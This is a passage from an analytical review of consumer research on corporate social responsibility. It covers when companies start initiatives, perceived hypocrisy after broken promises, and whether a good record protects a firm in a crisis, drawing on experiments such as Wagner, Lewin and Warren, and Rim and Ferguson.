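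Intentions to buy were 1.12 points lower when the environmental initiative was reactive rather than proactive. For the social initiatives, the difference was 0.36 points and was not statistically significant. Siddique attributes the larger environmental effect to people caring more about the environment than about social causes.

Becker-Olsen and Hill, Groza and colleagues, and Siddique did not isolate the effect of timing. That would require comparing two companies with the same scandal, one that started its programme a year before the news broke and one that started a month after. Even this comparison would be complicated, because the company that started early might look as though it had broken its word.

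### Companies that address their own harms

*The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Brand Sales* (Nickerson, Lowe and colleagues, 2021) studied 80 initiatives that the owners of 55 American grocery and household brands announced between 2002 and 2011. It compared each brand's weekly sales in the year before and the year after the announcement. The benchmark was other brands in the same product category that had announced no initiatives during that time.

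The researchers distinguished three types of initiative by how each related to the harm done by the brand's ordinary business. If a maker of bottled water used less plastic in its bottles, they would call that corrective. Giving money to recycling programmes without changing the bottles would be compensating. Supporting a literacy programme, which is unrelated to plastic, would only cultivate goodwill. A panel of 378 people classified the initiatives from the text of the press releases.

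| Type of initiative | Number | Change in brand sales | Change in intention to buy in laboratory experiments (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 27 | +1.0% | +0.87 |
| Compensating | 19 | +3.05% | +0.58 |
| Cultivating goodwill | 34 | −3.45% | +0.28 |

Nickerson and colleagues conclude that a brand should address the harm it causes before it gives to general charity. Their example is Coca-Cola, which celebrated having given $73 million in college scholarships around the time campaigners named it the world's worst plastic polluter for the third year running. By their reasoning, customers would rather the company reduce its plastic litter than fund scholarships.

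This seems to contradict the experiments on timing. Under this scheme, the early company in Groza's experiments was cultivating goodwill, because it gave money towards an environmental problem it hadn't caused, while the late company was correcting or compensating for damage it had caused. Students much preferred the early company, but the initiatives that raised sales in shops were like the late company's.

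The two studies measured different effects. Nickerson and colleagues compared each brand's sales before and after its initiative. A bottled-water brand's plastic waste existed before the announcement, so earlier sales already reflected any damage from it, and the change in sales reflects what the initiative added. Groza's study compared a company that had caused a problem with one that had not, so the students' ratings combine the damage from the harm with any benefit from the response. A company could lose a lot of goodwill by causing harm and then regain some of it through its response.

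Another difference is that Nickerson and colleagues studied the everyday side effects of making and selling products, not scandals. A company that uses less plastic in an ordinary year is acting early by the definition used here, so their results provide little evidence about timing itself. They suggest that admitting responsibility need not hurt a company, even though it reminds people of the harm.

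This may also help to explain why the reactive companies in Becker-Olsen and Hill's timing experiment did so badly. In the stories participants read, Home Depot helped homeless people find work but did not take back the employees it had laid off, and Toys R Us started programmes for missing children without making its shops any safer. Both responses were related to the harm but did not correct its cause, and people might have judged the companies less harshly if they had. Nickerson and colleagues cite a 2011 study of brand crises by Dutta and Pullig, which found that a company can repair attitudes to its brand by acknowledging the problem and planning to remedy it.

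The newer findings on reputation seem to conflict. Nickerson and colleagues found that corrective and compensating initiatives raised sales less for brands with a strong reputation for responsibility, presumably because customers already expected good conduct from them. Baghi and Antonetti found that after a crisis, only brands with a responsible image gained anything from an initiative beyond what an apology would bring. The situations differ, since a brand that has just been through a crisis has lost standing that it can recover. The measures also differ. For the sales analysis, Nickerson and colleagues measured reputation by counting sustainability items about a brand on a press-release service, which may reflect publicity more than customers' opinions.

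The sales figures also have weaknesses. Brands choose which initiatives to announce, and a healthy brand may choose differently from one in trouble. Nickerson and colleagues adjusted statistically for this and for prices, advertising, shop displays and press coverage, but they warn that their data can't support strong advice to companies. They also suggest that sales may have fallen after goodwill initiatives because the money came out of budgets for promotions and retailer support, which could happen even if customers weren't suspicious.

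The last column of the table comes from three laboratory experiments with 507 people, who read about an invented or unnamed brand of cereal, coffee or bottled water. The results only partly match the order found in shops. People in the laboratory responded best to brands that corrected their own harms, while in shops the brands that only compensated for their harms did better. Goodwill initiatives made people in the laboratory slightly more inclined to buy, but in shops they were associated with a fall in sales. Nickerson and colleagues attribute this to the laboratory procedure, in which people state their intentions, read one piece of news and then state their intentions again.

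Most of the evidence on early and late initiatives comes from questionnaire answers. The students read about a fictional company, and the adults in the continuing-education classes gave their opinions minutes after reading a single story. In Becker-Olsen and Hill's timing experiment, 52% of participants said they would boycott an irresponsible firm if they had a reasonable alternative. Saying so on a questionnaire commits them to nothing, and the preference for early initiatives may likewise be weaker when people shop than when they answer questions.

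## When conduct contradicts an earlier promise

In the experiments on timing, the company that acted early also had a clean record, because the scenario ended before anything could go wrong. Real companies operate for years after making a promise, and some eventually break it. Researchers measure the public's reaction as perceived hypocrisy, the belief that a company claims to be something it is not.

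### Promise first or conduct first

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate hypocrisy*, ran three experiments on such contradictions. In the first, some people read a company's statement about its social responsibility and then a report of conduct that contradicted it, while others read the two in the reverse order. Those who read the statement first thought the company more hypocritical. People who saw more hypocrisy were less willing to believe the company was socially responsible, and they liked it less as a result.

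Order is usually thought to matter because people can read a later promise as a change of heart. A company that pollutes a river and then promises to protect rivers may have learned its lesson, but if it makes the promise first, the pollution breaks it. *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another* recounts that Barden and colleagues had already found this pattern in judgments of individuals in 2005. A person seemed more hypocritical after praising a standard and then violating it than after doing the reverse. Observers saw less hypocrisy in the reverse order because they thought the person had reformed.

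This explanation depends on when the company made its promise, which may differ from when people hear of it. Someone might read today about child labour at a clothing company's supplier and learn next week that the company had promised five years ago to prevent it. That reader learned of the conduct first but has no reason to infer a change of heart. Companies should therefore benefit from the conduct-first order mainly when they made their promise after the conduct, and they can lose that benefit if journalists find an older promise.

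### Concrete promises and advance warnings

The second experiment varied how specific the promise was. When the promise came first, a concrete one produced more perceived hypocrisy than an abstract one. People can check whether a company kept a promise to cut its packaging by a third within two years, but a company that promised to respect the planet can say it still does after almost any failure. Wagner and colleagues found that how much abstract wording helped depended on the order, so vagueness does not help every company accused of hypocrisy.

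Vague promises also have a drawback that this experiment did not measure. While a company's record is clean, a vague promise is weaker evidence of sincerity than a concrete one, because breaking it would hurt the company less. An AI developer that names the test result at which it will stop training a model takes a larger risk than one that promises to be careful, and gives the public more evidence to judge it by.

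Some scholars defend promises that a company cannot yet keep. *Corporate Social (Ir) responsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy* (Chen, Hang and colleagues) describes a 2013 argument by Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen that announcing an ideal can help bring it about, even if the organisation doesn't fully live up to it. Standards of responsibility keep rising, and a company that spoke only of what it had already achieved would never commit to more. If that is right, a public that punishes every gap between words and deeds will discourage some useful promises along with the empty ones.

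The third experiment tested whether inoculation could soften the punishment. Inoculation, a term the psychologist William McGuire borrowed from medicine, means giving people a weak form of a criticism in advance so that the full version affects them less. In this experiment, the inoculation was a warning that the company might fall short of its standards. The warning reduced perceived hypocrisy and the resulting damage, whether the promise or the conduct came first.

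A dishonest company can issue the same warning, though. If every promise came with a line about the difficulty of meeting high standards, the line would protect companies that never tried as much as those that tried and failed. To tell them apart, a reader would need to know how specific the warning was and whether the company said anything when it fell short.

### Why a false claim can be worse than silence

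A bad act can make people angrier when it breaks a promise. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people dislike hypocrites for misleading others about their conduct. On this account, moral talk leads listeners to expect good behaviour, so hypocrites gain a reputation they have not earned. People might instead be reacting to a company that seems inconsistent or too weak to meet its own standards.

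The five studies behind this theory concerned individuals. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the first, in which 619 people read four stories about possible wrongdoing: an athlete who took drugs, a student who cheated in an exam, an employee who missed a deadline on a team project, and a member of a hiking club who was unfaithful. In some versions the person being judged condemned the wrongdoing, and in others somebody else did. Some versions also revealed how the person being judged had behaved. Condemning the act improved participants' opinion of the speaker only when they had no direct information about the speaker's own conduct, because they were using the condemnation as a substitute for that information.

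In the second study, condemning bad behaviour improved a person's reputation more than directly stating that they did not engage in it. In the third, where the person did engage in it, people thought worse of someone who downloaded music illegally while condemning the practice than of someone who downloaded it and denied doing so. This is hard to explain if people object only to lying, because the person who denied it lied more directly.

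The fourth study provided the strongest evidence. Participants read about "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Although the hypocrites' words and deeds still conflicted and they had not reformed, participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. In the fifth study, hypocrites confessed to a different wrong of similar seriousness, and this did not help them. A confession helped only if it corrected the false impression that the condemnation had created.

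False signalling can also explain the results about companies. A promise that precedes bad conduct misleads the public until they learn of the conduct. A promise made after they know about it can't mislead them about the past, although it may still mislead them about the future. An advance warning makes the false impression weaker from the start. The change-of-heart explanation accounts for the effect of order but doesn't easily explain the results for honest hypocrites, who promise no improvement, so false signalling explains more of the evidence.

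It also suggests that a warning has limited effect. A company that admits in general terms that nobody is perfect, and then hides a specific failure, resembles the hypocrites in the fifth study more than those in the fourth. The theory also predicts that a company that attacks its competitors' standards will gain more at first than one that makes an ordinary promise, and lose more if it turns out to do the same things. An ordinary promise is closer to a direct statement about one's own conduct, which earned people less credit than condemning others did and drew a milder penalty when false. Nobody in these studies judged a company, so applying the results to companies is an inference.

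A false claim does not always make people feel more betrayed than a true one. *AI-washing* (2025) describes an experiment that varied whether a firm used artificial intelligence and whether it said it did. Feelings of betrayal averaged 5.51 when the firm used AI but denied it, and 4.37 when it truthfully said it did not use AI. When the firm falsely claimed to use AI, the average was 5.20, not reliably different from the 5.06 when it truthfully said it did. This fits the idea that people resent undeserved moral credit, since a boast about technology claims little virtue. But the high score for firms that truthfully said they used AI suggests that many participants also disliked AI, or talk of it, whether or not the firm was honest.

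### Missed results and ulterior motives

A company can break a promise deliberately or by honestly trying to keep it and failing. *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy* (Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, 2020) distinguishes three perceptions that earlier researchers had treated as one. Moral hypocrisy is the perception that a company deceives people to look better than it is. Behavioural hypocrisy is the perception that its words and deeds do not match, whatever the reason. A hypocrisy attribution is the overall judgment that the company is a hypocrite, and either of the other two perceptions can lead to it.

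*Effect of Matching Between the Adopted Corporate Response Strategy and the Type* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates moral hypocrisy with Volkswagen, which said it valued the environment while cheating in emissions tests. Behavioural hypocrisy can arise when a company makes an ambitious commitment and then fails to meet expectations, and people may decide the company is unreliable without thinking it malicious. The 2020 framework implies that behavioural hypocrisy contributes less than moral hypocrisy to the overall judgment, so people should judge a company less harshly for missing a target than for deceiving them.

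Lewin and Warren (2024) tested something close to this in *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information*. They distinguish results-based hypocrisy, when a company achieves less than it claims, from motive-based hypocrisy, when its other actions suggest that it never cared about the goal. Both terms come from *When Aspirational Talk Backfires* (Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter, 2022), a study of employees at a cosmetics company.

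Their first study asked 338 students to compare two situations involving an invented company, Nova. In the first, Nova reported progress on community investment, carbon emissions and human rights, while a news organisation reported that all three had got worse. In the second, both reported that all three had got worse. On a scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 meant the strongest preference for the second situation, the average answer was 5.01. Students who preferred the second situation mostly talked about honesty. One wrote that "Nova isn't pretending to be something it's not". About half of those who preferred the first said that some sign of improvement was better than none.

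The second study used a real company, the construction equipment maker Caterpillar. All 300 participants saw part of a Caterpillar sustainability report, and half also read a news article reporting that the company had spent more than $16 million on lobbying and almost $1 million on political contributions, mainly to block action on climate change. Perceived hypocrisy averaged 5.27 among those who read the article and 3.03 among those who did not. Adjusting for participants' earlier opinions of Caterpillar made little difference. When participants could reply to a cheerful tweet from the company, those who had read the article were far more likely to do so, with comments such as "It's too bad that you don't practice what you preach".

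That design can't show whether people were reacting to hypocrisy or just to bad news, because everyone who read the article had already seen the sustainability report. The third study came closer to separating the two. Nova's own report was either good or bad, and *Forbes* praised it, criticised it or said nothing. Perceived hypocrisy averaged 4.34 when the two sources disagreed and 3.81 otherwise. Lewin and Warren write that people were 43 times more likely to accuse the company of hypocrisy in a post when the sources disagreed, but their regression coefficient corresponds to odds about seven times higher.

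The gap of 0.53 points is much smaller than the 2.24 in the Caterpillar study. One reason is that the comparison group now included companies that had admitted the bad news about them. Another is that the group whose sources disagreed included companies that reported negatively on themselves and then received praise from *Forbes*, which hardly anyone would call hypocritical. The effect of a false boast alone is probably between the two figures.

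In the next study, 107 adults divided imaginary retirement savings among seven companies. Those who saw independent figures that contradicted Nova's report thought the company more hypocritical, and this perception accounted for a fall of about eight percentage points in the share they would invest in it. They were also less interested in working for Nova or buying from it. In the study after that, 156 British adults read about an invented equipment maker that published environmental goals, and half learned that it had spent money to block action on climate change. Learning this raised perceived hypocrisy by 1.31 points, which in turn increased moral outrage.

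The sixth study compared the two kinds of hypocrisy directly, with 450 participants and two real companies. Clorox, which makes cleaning products, had come first in a poll about the reputations of 100 companies, and the agricultural company Monsanto had come 98th. Participants saw graphs, supposedly from the company, that showed its social performance improving. Some then read that *Forbes* had found no progress on the company's goals. Others read that the company had spent more than $3 million fighting laws on carbon emissions. The figures below are increases in perceived hypocrisy compared with people who saw only the graphs.

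| What *Forbes* reported | Monsanto | Clorox |
|---|---|---|
| No progress on its goals | +0.62 | +1.30 |
| Lobbying against its goals | +0.52 | +1.27 |

Missed results and ulterior motives produced almost the same reaction. Lewin and Warren conclude that even well-meaning companies are punished as hypocrites when they fall short, but their materials do not quite support that. The company in the results condition missed its target and had also published graphs showing steady improvement when an investigation found none. A reader could reasonably conclude that the company had falsified its results, which would be deception just as a secret lobbying campaign is. The third and fourth studies have the same problem.

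A fair test of honest failure would include a company that misses its goal and reports the miss itself. The first study suggests that people would treat this company more kindly, as does work by Jordan and colleagues on honest hypocrites. Lewin and Warren recommend research on such admissions and cite a 2014 finding by Fennis and Stroebe that consumers respond better when a company with a weak reputation discloses its own bad news.

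Contradictory news also hurt Clorox about twice as much as Monsanto. Lewin and Warren had expected the reverse. They suggest that people believe a credible company's reports and disregard a discredited one's, so Clorox's readers had more reason to feel misled. However, Clorox may not have ended up with the worse score, because people already thought worse of Monsanto before they read any news. The two companies also differ in much besides credibility, so the comparison needs to be repeated with other companies.

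### Talking and acting separately

The research so far compares companies that talk about responsibility, but *An Attribution Theory Approach to Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Communication* (Ginder, 2016) also included companies that say nothing. Its experiment, with 559 American consumers, described companies in four positions on the environment, treatment of workers or inclusion of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people. Participants judged how far each company acted from internal motives (its own convictions) and external motives (what it could gain from others or had to show them).

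| Position | Talks about responsibility | Acts responsibly | Motives people saw more strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Yes | Yes | Internal and external |
| Discreet | No | Yes | Internal |
| Washing | Yes | No | External |
| Apathetic | No | No | Neither |

People attributed a company's responsible actions to conviction, an internal motive, and its talk about responsibility to concern for its image, an external one. They did so even when the company did what it said. People who saw stronger internal motives thought a company more sincere and less hypocritical, while external motives had the opposite effect. Talking about responsibility therefore makes people slightly more suspicious of a company even before it has broken a promise.

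People judge the discreet company most favorably, but only because the experimenter told them what it had done. Outside the laboratory, most customers would never find out, so a responsible company often has to choose between some suspicion and no credit.

Lewin and Warren cite a 2018 study by Carlos and Lewis suggesting that firms sometimes don't publicise an environmental certification because they fear the reaction if they later slip up. They also cite Hafenbrädl and Waeger, who found in 2021 that people perceive more hypocrisy when a company gives moral reasons for its responsibility than when it gives business reasons. A company that gives business reasons claims less about its character, so later misconduct contradicts less of what it said.

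### When an early promise is worth making

A company gets credit for an early promise as long as its conduct is consistent with it. Once people find out that it is not, they judge the company more harshly than if it had promised nothing. This is why early initiatives help companies in one set of experiments and early promises hurt them in another.

A company deciding whether to promise has to weigh one against the other. Suppose a promise raises its standing by *g* points while its record is clean, and leaves it *l* points lower than silence would have done if a contradiction comes to light. If *q* is the probability of that happening, the promise pays on average when

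(1 − *q*) × *g* > *q* × *l*,

or when *q* is less than *g* / (*g* + *l*).

Suppose a company that makes a promise loses 2 points if it is exposed for breaking it (*l*) and gains 1 point otherwise (*g*). Promising then benefits the company on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in three. A careful company with a 10% chance of exposure gains 0.7 points on average, while a careless one with a 50% chance loses 0.5. Only the careful company has a reason to promise, so the public can treat a promise as evidence of care. The penalty for hypocrisy therefore helps make an early promise believable. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is the same as in Spence's account of education.

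The penalty can discourage a careless company from making promises only if people find out when it breaks them. If journalists uncovered only one in five of the careless company's breaches, its chance of exposure would fall from 50% to 10%, and it would gain as much from promising as the careful company did before. A company may also care more about the credit than the penalty because the credit comes sooner. One that needs to hire staff or raise money this year can benefit from a promise it expects to break in five years.

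The size of the loss depends on how closely the conduct relates to the promise. Chen and colleagues found that people perceive more hypocrisy when a company's good and bad deeds concern the same issue. A company known for protecting forests looks more hypocritical if it clears one than if it underpays its staff. So a company that builds its name on a single cause has the most to lose when it acts against that cause.

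### Years of mixed news

Participants in these experiments typically read two or three short texts and answered questions minutes later. A real company's customers may hear a promise, forget it, read about a scandal, see an advertisement, and then hear a new promise. No experiment described here followed people through such a sequence. Lewin and Warren acknowledge that they used only two sources of information, whereas social media would supply many at once.

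Whether the effect of order would survive depends on how people remember the promise. They might treat it as one piece of news among many and roughly average them all. Its place in the sequence would then matter a great deal when there are two items and hardly at all when there are forty. Or they might remember the promise as the standard for judging whatever the company does next, in which case its effect would return with each new breach for as long as anyone remembered it. Companies help people remember a promise by repeating it in their advertising, and critics do the same by quoting it back at them.

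Repeated failures also blur the distinction between promising before bad conduct and promising after it. Suppose a company promises to stop polluting, pollutes, apologises with a second promise, and pollutes again. The second promise followed bad conduct, so people could have read it as a change of heart. Once the company pollutes again, it becomes another promise made first and then broken. A promise made after bad conduct is therefore protected only until the next failure, and after several rounds people may stop believing in reform at all.

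Many people would not notice that a company had broken an earlier promise. *When the private and the public self don't align* (Demasi and Voegtlin, 2022) describes research suggesting that people's motivation and general vigilance affect whether they detect a mismatch between words and deeds. Those who do detect one call it hypocrisy only if they think the company has gained undeserved moral credit. Experiments present the promise and the breach together, but outside the laboratory someone has to connect them, so the experimental results probably reflect the reactions of journalists, campaigners and devoted customers better than those of the general public.

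The evidence that the penalty for contradiction lasts is stronger than the evidence that the effect of order lasts. Caterpillar was an established company, so participants could already have had an opinion of it, yet one article changed their view of its honesty. Chen and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Janney and Gove, which found that companies' share prices fell further after misconduct in an area where they had claimed to be responsible. Lewin and Warren discuss research by Ioannou and colleagues that linked greenwashing (exaggerated environmental claims) to lower customer satisfaction across many American firms. These were real companies with long and mixed histories. Neither study shows how much worse it is to have promised first, and the effect of order that Wagner and colleagues found would probably shrink as people forgot the order of events.

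## Whether a good record protects a company when something goes wrong

Wagner and colleagues found that an early promise can make later misconduct look more hypocritical. Other researchers expect early good conduct to work like insurance, because people who admire a company's record will tend to see a harm as a mistake. Researchers have found evidence for both. In *CSR in times of crisis*, Koch, Viererbl and colleagues (2024) say responsibility activities can be both a blessing and a burden for a company in trouble.

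### Good conduct as evidence of character

The best-known version of the insurance argument is in Godfrey's *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth* (2005), which summarises it as "good deeds earn chits" and bases it on criminal law. In common law, an offence normally requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*) as well as a harmful act. A guilty mind can mean intending the harm, knowing about it, or being negligent or reckless.

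Godfrey assumes that the public judges companies in much the same way. When a factory pollutes a river, people can see the damage but have to guess what the managers were thinking. A record of good conduct then serves as character evidence that makes malice or recklessness seem less likely, so people punish the company less.

A good record protects the value of a company's relationships, such as employees' commitment, customers' attachment to a brand and regulators' acceptance. A company can't buy ordinary insurance for these because they differ from firm to firm, nobody can measure the loss precisely, and managers often cause the loss on purpose, for instance by closing a plant.

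Good deeds provide this protection only if people approve of the cause and believe the company's support is genuine. Godfrey's example of failure is AT&T, an American telephone company that had long donated to Planned Parenthood, which provides contraception and abortions. The donations offended opponents of abortion, and in 1990 AT&T gave in to their pressure and stopped. This angered supporters of abortion rights, who could conclude that AT&T had never believed in the cause. The opponents had no reason to think the company shared their beliefs either, since it had acted only under pressure.

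### How much protection is worth buying

Godfrey uses the economics of insurance to work out how much a company should spend on good deeds. Suppose it has safe assets worth *A* and relationships worth *L*, and will lose the relationships with probability *α*. Its expected wealth is *A* + (1 − *α*) × *L*. If it could protect the relationships completely by spending *p*, its wealth would be *A* + *L* − *p*. The two amounts are equal when

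*p* = *α* × *L*.

With relationships worth $500 million and a 4% chance of losing them, the company should spend up to $20 million. (These numbers are invented, and no record of good conduct protects a company completely.)

Here *α* depends on how likely the company is to do something bad. If the chance of loss doubles to 8%, the amount worth spending doubles to $40 million. A company that expects to cause harm therefore has more reason to build a record of good deeds than a careful company. An observer who realised this would find a large donation less reassuring, for the same reason that employers in Spence's model learn nothing from a qualification that every applicant finds worth getting.

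Godfrey partly anticipates the difficulty, noting that philanthropy is unlikely to earn much moral credit if people think its motive is purely economic. So philanthropy protects a company's reputation best among people who don't suspect the company of giving for that purpose.

### From the record to the reaction

A good record protects a company only if it changes how people explain the harm, and that explanation changes how they treat the company. In 2004, Jill Klein and Niraj Dawar examined these links in a product-harm crisis, a well-publicised case of a defective or dangerous product. They found that a company's reputation for responsibility affected people's beliefs about the cause. Those beliefs affected how much people blamed the company, and blame affected their opinion of the brand and their willingness to buy it.

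When something goes wrong, people form beliefs about whether the cause lay inside the company, whether the company could have controlled it, and whether it is likely to persist. A contaminated batch of food might come from a supplier's one-off error or from years of saving money on hygiene. Klein and Dawar found that people blame a brand more when they think the problem is lasting. A good record can make the one-off error seem more likely.

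*The Antecedents and Consequences of Defensive Attributions in Product-Harm Crises* (2010) presents a separate model in which people who blamed the company more also had worse attitudes to its brand, were less willing to buy from it and were more likely to advise others against it. In that model, blame also depended on how severe the harm seemed, so a good record is only one influence on it.

### A vaccine recall

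Rim and Ferguson, in *Proactive Versus Reactive CSR in a Crisis*, tested CSR initiatives from before and after a crisis in one experiment. They gave 371 American consumers a profile of an invented drug company. Some profiles described its history of community work, and others covered only its products and finances. Participants then read that the company had recalled a vaccine after someone tampered with it. In one version the company could have prevented the tampering, and in the other it was a victim.

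Some participants also read a press release about a new programme in Africa, which offered either mass vaccination or computer skills training. The rest did not read about a new programme.

An earlier record of responsibility raised the company's reputation after the crisis by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. That was almost as much as the effect of being a victim of the crisis rather than at fault, which was 1.13 points.

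That comparison probably overstates how much a good record protects a company. The reputation questionnaire covers several aspects of a company, including its social responsibility, so people who had just read about community work would naturally rate it higher on some questions. Rim and Ferguson also didn't ask for opinions before the crisis, so a company with a good record could have finished ahead only because it started ahead, without its record reducing the damage.

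The record improved the company's reputation more when the crisis was preventable than when the company was a victim, which is better evidence of protection. The insurance argument predicts this, since a blameless company has little need for evidence of good character. The comparison used only the participants who had not read about a new programme. There were about 120 of them in four groups, so it needs repeating with a larger sample.

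Rim and Ferguson also asked how altruistic the company seemed. The benefit of an earlier record was 1.04 points overall, but only 0.30 among people who gave the same answer. Beliefs about motive accounted for roughly 70% of that benefit, although general liking for the company could have raised both ratings. The record did not improve perceived altruism any more in the preventable crisis than in the other one, so it is unclear whether beliefs about motive produced the extra protection.

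Overall, the new programmes made no reliable difference to the company's reputation or its perceived altruism. The two exceptions both involved the company without an earlier record. The computer training did better than no programme after a preventable crisis, and better than the vaccinations when the company was a victim. Rim and Ferguson suggest that a company with no record should choose a cause unrelated to its crisis.

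This advice may not conflict with what Nickerson and colleagues found about companies that correct their own harms, because Rim and Ferguson's experiment did not test a correction. Vaccinating people in Africa would not have stopped anyone tampering with the company's products. The exceptions also come from comparing small groups of about 30 people each, and Rim and Ferguson had not predicted this pattern.

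The length of a company's record also matters. In a 2009 study that Rim and Ferguson cite, Joëlle Vanhamme and Bas Grobben found that answering bad publicity by pointing to responsible conduct worked better for companies with a long history of it than for those with a short one. This was because people were more sceptical of claims with little history behind them.

That scepticism is reasonable. A company that sees trouble coming can start a programme the year before, but it can't build a ten-year record in that time. A long-running programme has also cost more, and the company has had more opportunities to abandon it.

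### Warmth, motives and hypocrisy

Chen and colleagues tested whether a strong record makes a company seem less hypocritical. They drew on a theory that people judge companies, as they judge each other, on warmth (kindness, sincerity and trustworthiness) and competence (the ability to carry out intentions). They expected a strong record to make a company seem warm, so that people would believe it had a genuine motive for its good deeds and be less inclined to call it a hypocrite when it caused harm.

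All four experiments used an invented retailer. In the strong version of its record, it gave 80% more than the industry average to reduce unemployment among rural young people. It gave £2 million every year whether or not profits were good, and its staff spent 240,000 paid hours helping charities. In the weak version, it gave only 30% of the industry average and gave nothing in some bad years.

In the first experiment, which involved 100 Americans and no harm, people thought the retailer with the strong record was warmer but no more competent. The next three experiments included a harm. In one, the retailer opened a shop on wetlands, and the local bird population fell by 55%. In another, it closed an unprofitable shop and found new jobs for most of its senior and middle-ranking staff but not for its young workers.

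The table shows average perceived hypocrisy after the harm. Higher numbers mean that people thought the retailer more hypocritical.

| Participants and scale | Strong record | Weak record | No information about its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 Britons, seven-point scale | 3.76 | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| 325 Britons, seven-point scale | 3.75 | 4.42 | 4.50 |
| 576 Americans, eleven-point scale | 5.57 | 7.49 | 7.65 |

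A strong record reduced perceived hypocrisy in all three experiments, while a weak one had about the same effect as no information. The difference between a strong record and no information was clear in two experiments but not statistically significant in the smallest (*p* = 0.09).

Wagner's experiment, whose results look like the reverse of these, varied the order of promise and misconduct, whereas Chen and colleagues always described the record first and varied how good it was. The retailer they described had also spent money and staff time for years, which is harder to fake than a statement. So a company can benefit from having done more, even if people would have judged it less harshly had they heard its promises after the misconduct. However, Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Shim and Yang that found no effect of a company's earlier record on perceived hypocrisy.

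The evidence about motive is stronger than the evidence about warmth. In the three experiments with a harm, people who thought the retailer had a genuine motive saw less hypocrisy, and this belief accounted for much of the benefit of a strong record. The first experiment's estimate for warmth has the wrong sign. The record's effect on belief in a genuine motive grew from 2.04 to 2.21 points once the analysis adjusted for warmth, which implies that warmth slightly reduced that belief. Chen and colleagues attribute the minus sign to a scale on which low numbers meant high warmth, but reversing the scale would not change the sign. The later experiments do support their account.

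They also separate two ways in which a record might help, following work on individuals by Daniel Effron and Benoît Monin. Good deeds may work like a bank deposit, so that enough of them offset a bad one. Or they may change how people interpret the bad deed, for example by making it look like an accident. Godfrey's argument is about interpretation. Offsetting could help a company even when everyone agreed that it had acted deliberately, but reinterpretation helps only if what happened has more than one plausible explanation.

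### Falling further but landing higher

Researchers can disagree about whether a good record protects a company because some look at where its standing ends up and others at how far it falls. In the earlier worked example, a scandal lowered the chance that a firm was sincere from 0.56 to 0.30 if it had acted early, and from 0.18 to 0.07 if it had not.

The early firm lost 0.26 and the other only 0.11, so a researcher who measured the change would say that the record made the scandal more damaging, while one who measured the final level would say that it protected the firm. Both would be correct, and the observer has treated the two firms exactly the same way. A record is a real liability only if the company ends up worse off than a similar company without one.

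### Sincere brands and loyal customers

Jennifer Aaker, Susan Fournier and Adam Brasel reported something closer to a liability in *When Good Brands Do Bad* (2004). They set up an online photography service and had people use it for two months. Some customers dealt with a "sincere" brand, which was warm and wholesome, and others with an "exciting" one, which was youthful and irreverent. The service told some customers that it had accidentally lost their photo albums, then later recovered them and apologised.

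Among customers whose albums were not lost, relationships with the sincere brand deepened over time, while those with the exciting brand faded. When albums were lost, relationships with the sincere brand suffered, and those with the exciting brand showed signs of revival. The researchers traced the difference to customers' beliefs about how good a partner the brand was.

The exciting brand may have recovered because customers expected little from it and were pleasantly surprised by the apology. They expected the sincere brand to look after them, and losing their photographs was a clear failure to do so, even if it was an accident. A higher starting point might explain the sincere brand's larger fall, but it can't explain the exciting brand's recovery.

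The result counts against a simple version of the insurance argument, in which a warm image always earns leniency, but less strongly against the argument that a good record protects a company. The sincere brand had an appealing style and a few weeks of good service, but no history of costly good deeds, so it resembled the companies with short histories in Vanhamme and Grobben's research more than Chen's generous retailer. Its customers had also suffered a loss themselves, whereas Chen's participants read about harm to birds and other people's jobs.

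In *Customer Betrayal and Retaliation* (2008), Yany Grégoire and Robert Fisher studied how customers react when a company serves them badly and then fails to put things right. Customers who felt betrayed tried to restore fairness by any means they could, including retaliation. Customers with a closer relationship to the company felt more betrayed when it treated them unfairly.

Betrayal differs from disappointment because it involves a broken obligation. A passenger who has flown with an airline for twenty years may feel that it owes them something, and may take a refusal to help as a personal insult. Someone flying with it for the first time would probably just choose another airline. Loyalty can therefore make a customer angrier when they complain. However, Grégoire and Fisher's results concern failures the company did not put right, and a loyal customer may forgive a mistake that the company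 corrects quickly.

Neither study concerned CSR. A company's loyal customers and the people who admire its environmental work may be different people. The findings are most relevant to people who are close to a company, are attached to what it stands for, and could feel that a breach was directed at them.

### How clear the cause is

Godfrey predicts that good deeds protect a company most when the rest of its conduct is hard to judge, perhaps because the law is undeveloped or people disagree about what is right. Good deeds only confirm what people already think when that conduct is plainly good, and they are worth least when it is plainly bad, where they can make matters worse by looking hypocritical. Godfrey writes that no amount of philanthropy could have saved the energy company Enron or its auditor Arthur Andersen from harsh punishment, because both had violated fundamental ethical obligations.

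Rim and Ferguson found that the record helped more when the company was clearly responsible for the crisis. This is consistent with the prediction, because people who knew that the company could have prevented the tampering still did not know whether it had been greedy, careless or merely slow. A record should help most when people know that the company caused the harm but do not know why. It helps little if the company has plainly committed fraud, and not at all if everyone already considers it innocent. No experiment described here compared all three situations, so this remains a prediction.

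Critics accused Unocal, an American oil and gas company, and its partners of repressing local people in Burma, supporting the totalitarian government and damaging the environment around a gas pipeline. Unocal denied the charges and pointed to its spending on schools, health care and infrastructure in the region. Godfrey interprets this response as implying that a company that builds schools would not knowingly violate human rights.

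The argument is weak if the spending was small compared with what the pipeline earned, because an uncaring company might have paid for the same schools to keep the project going. The schools would be better evidence if Unocal had built them where it had nothing to gain.

The type of harm also matters. Toronto Metropolitan University describes a review of 74 studies, published over four decades, of companies that violated ethical norms. According to the university, a faulty product makes people doubt a company's competence, while moral harm makes them doubt its values, which is much harder to recover from. Because a record of responsibility is evidence about a company's values, it can help most in a moral crisis, unless the crisis shows that the record was a sham.

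### Whether the harm contradicts the promise

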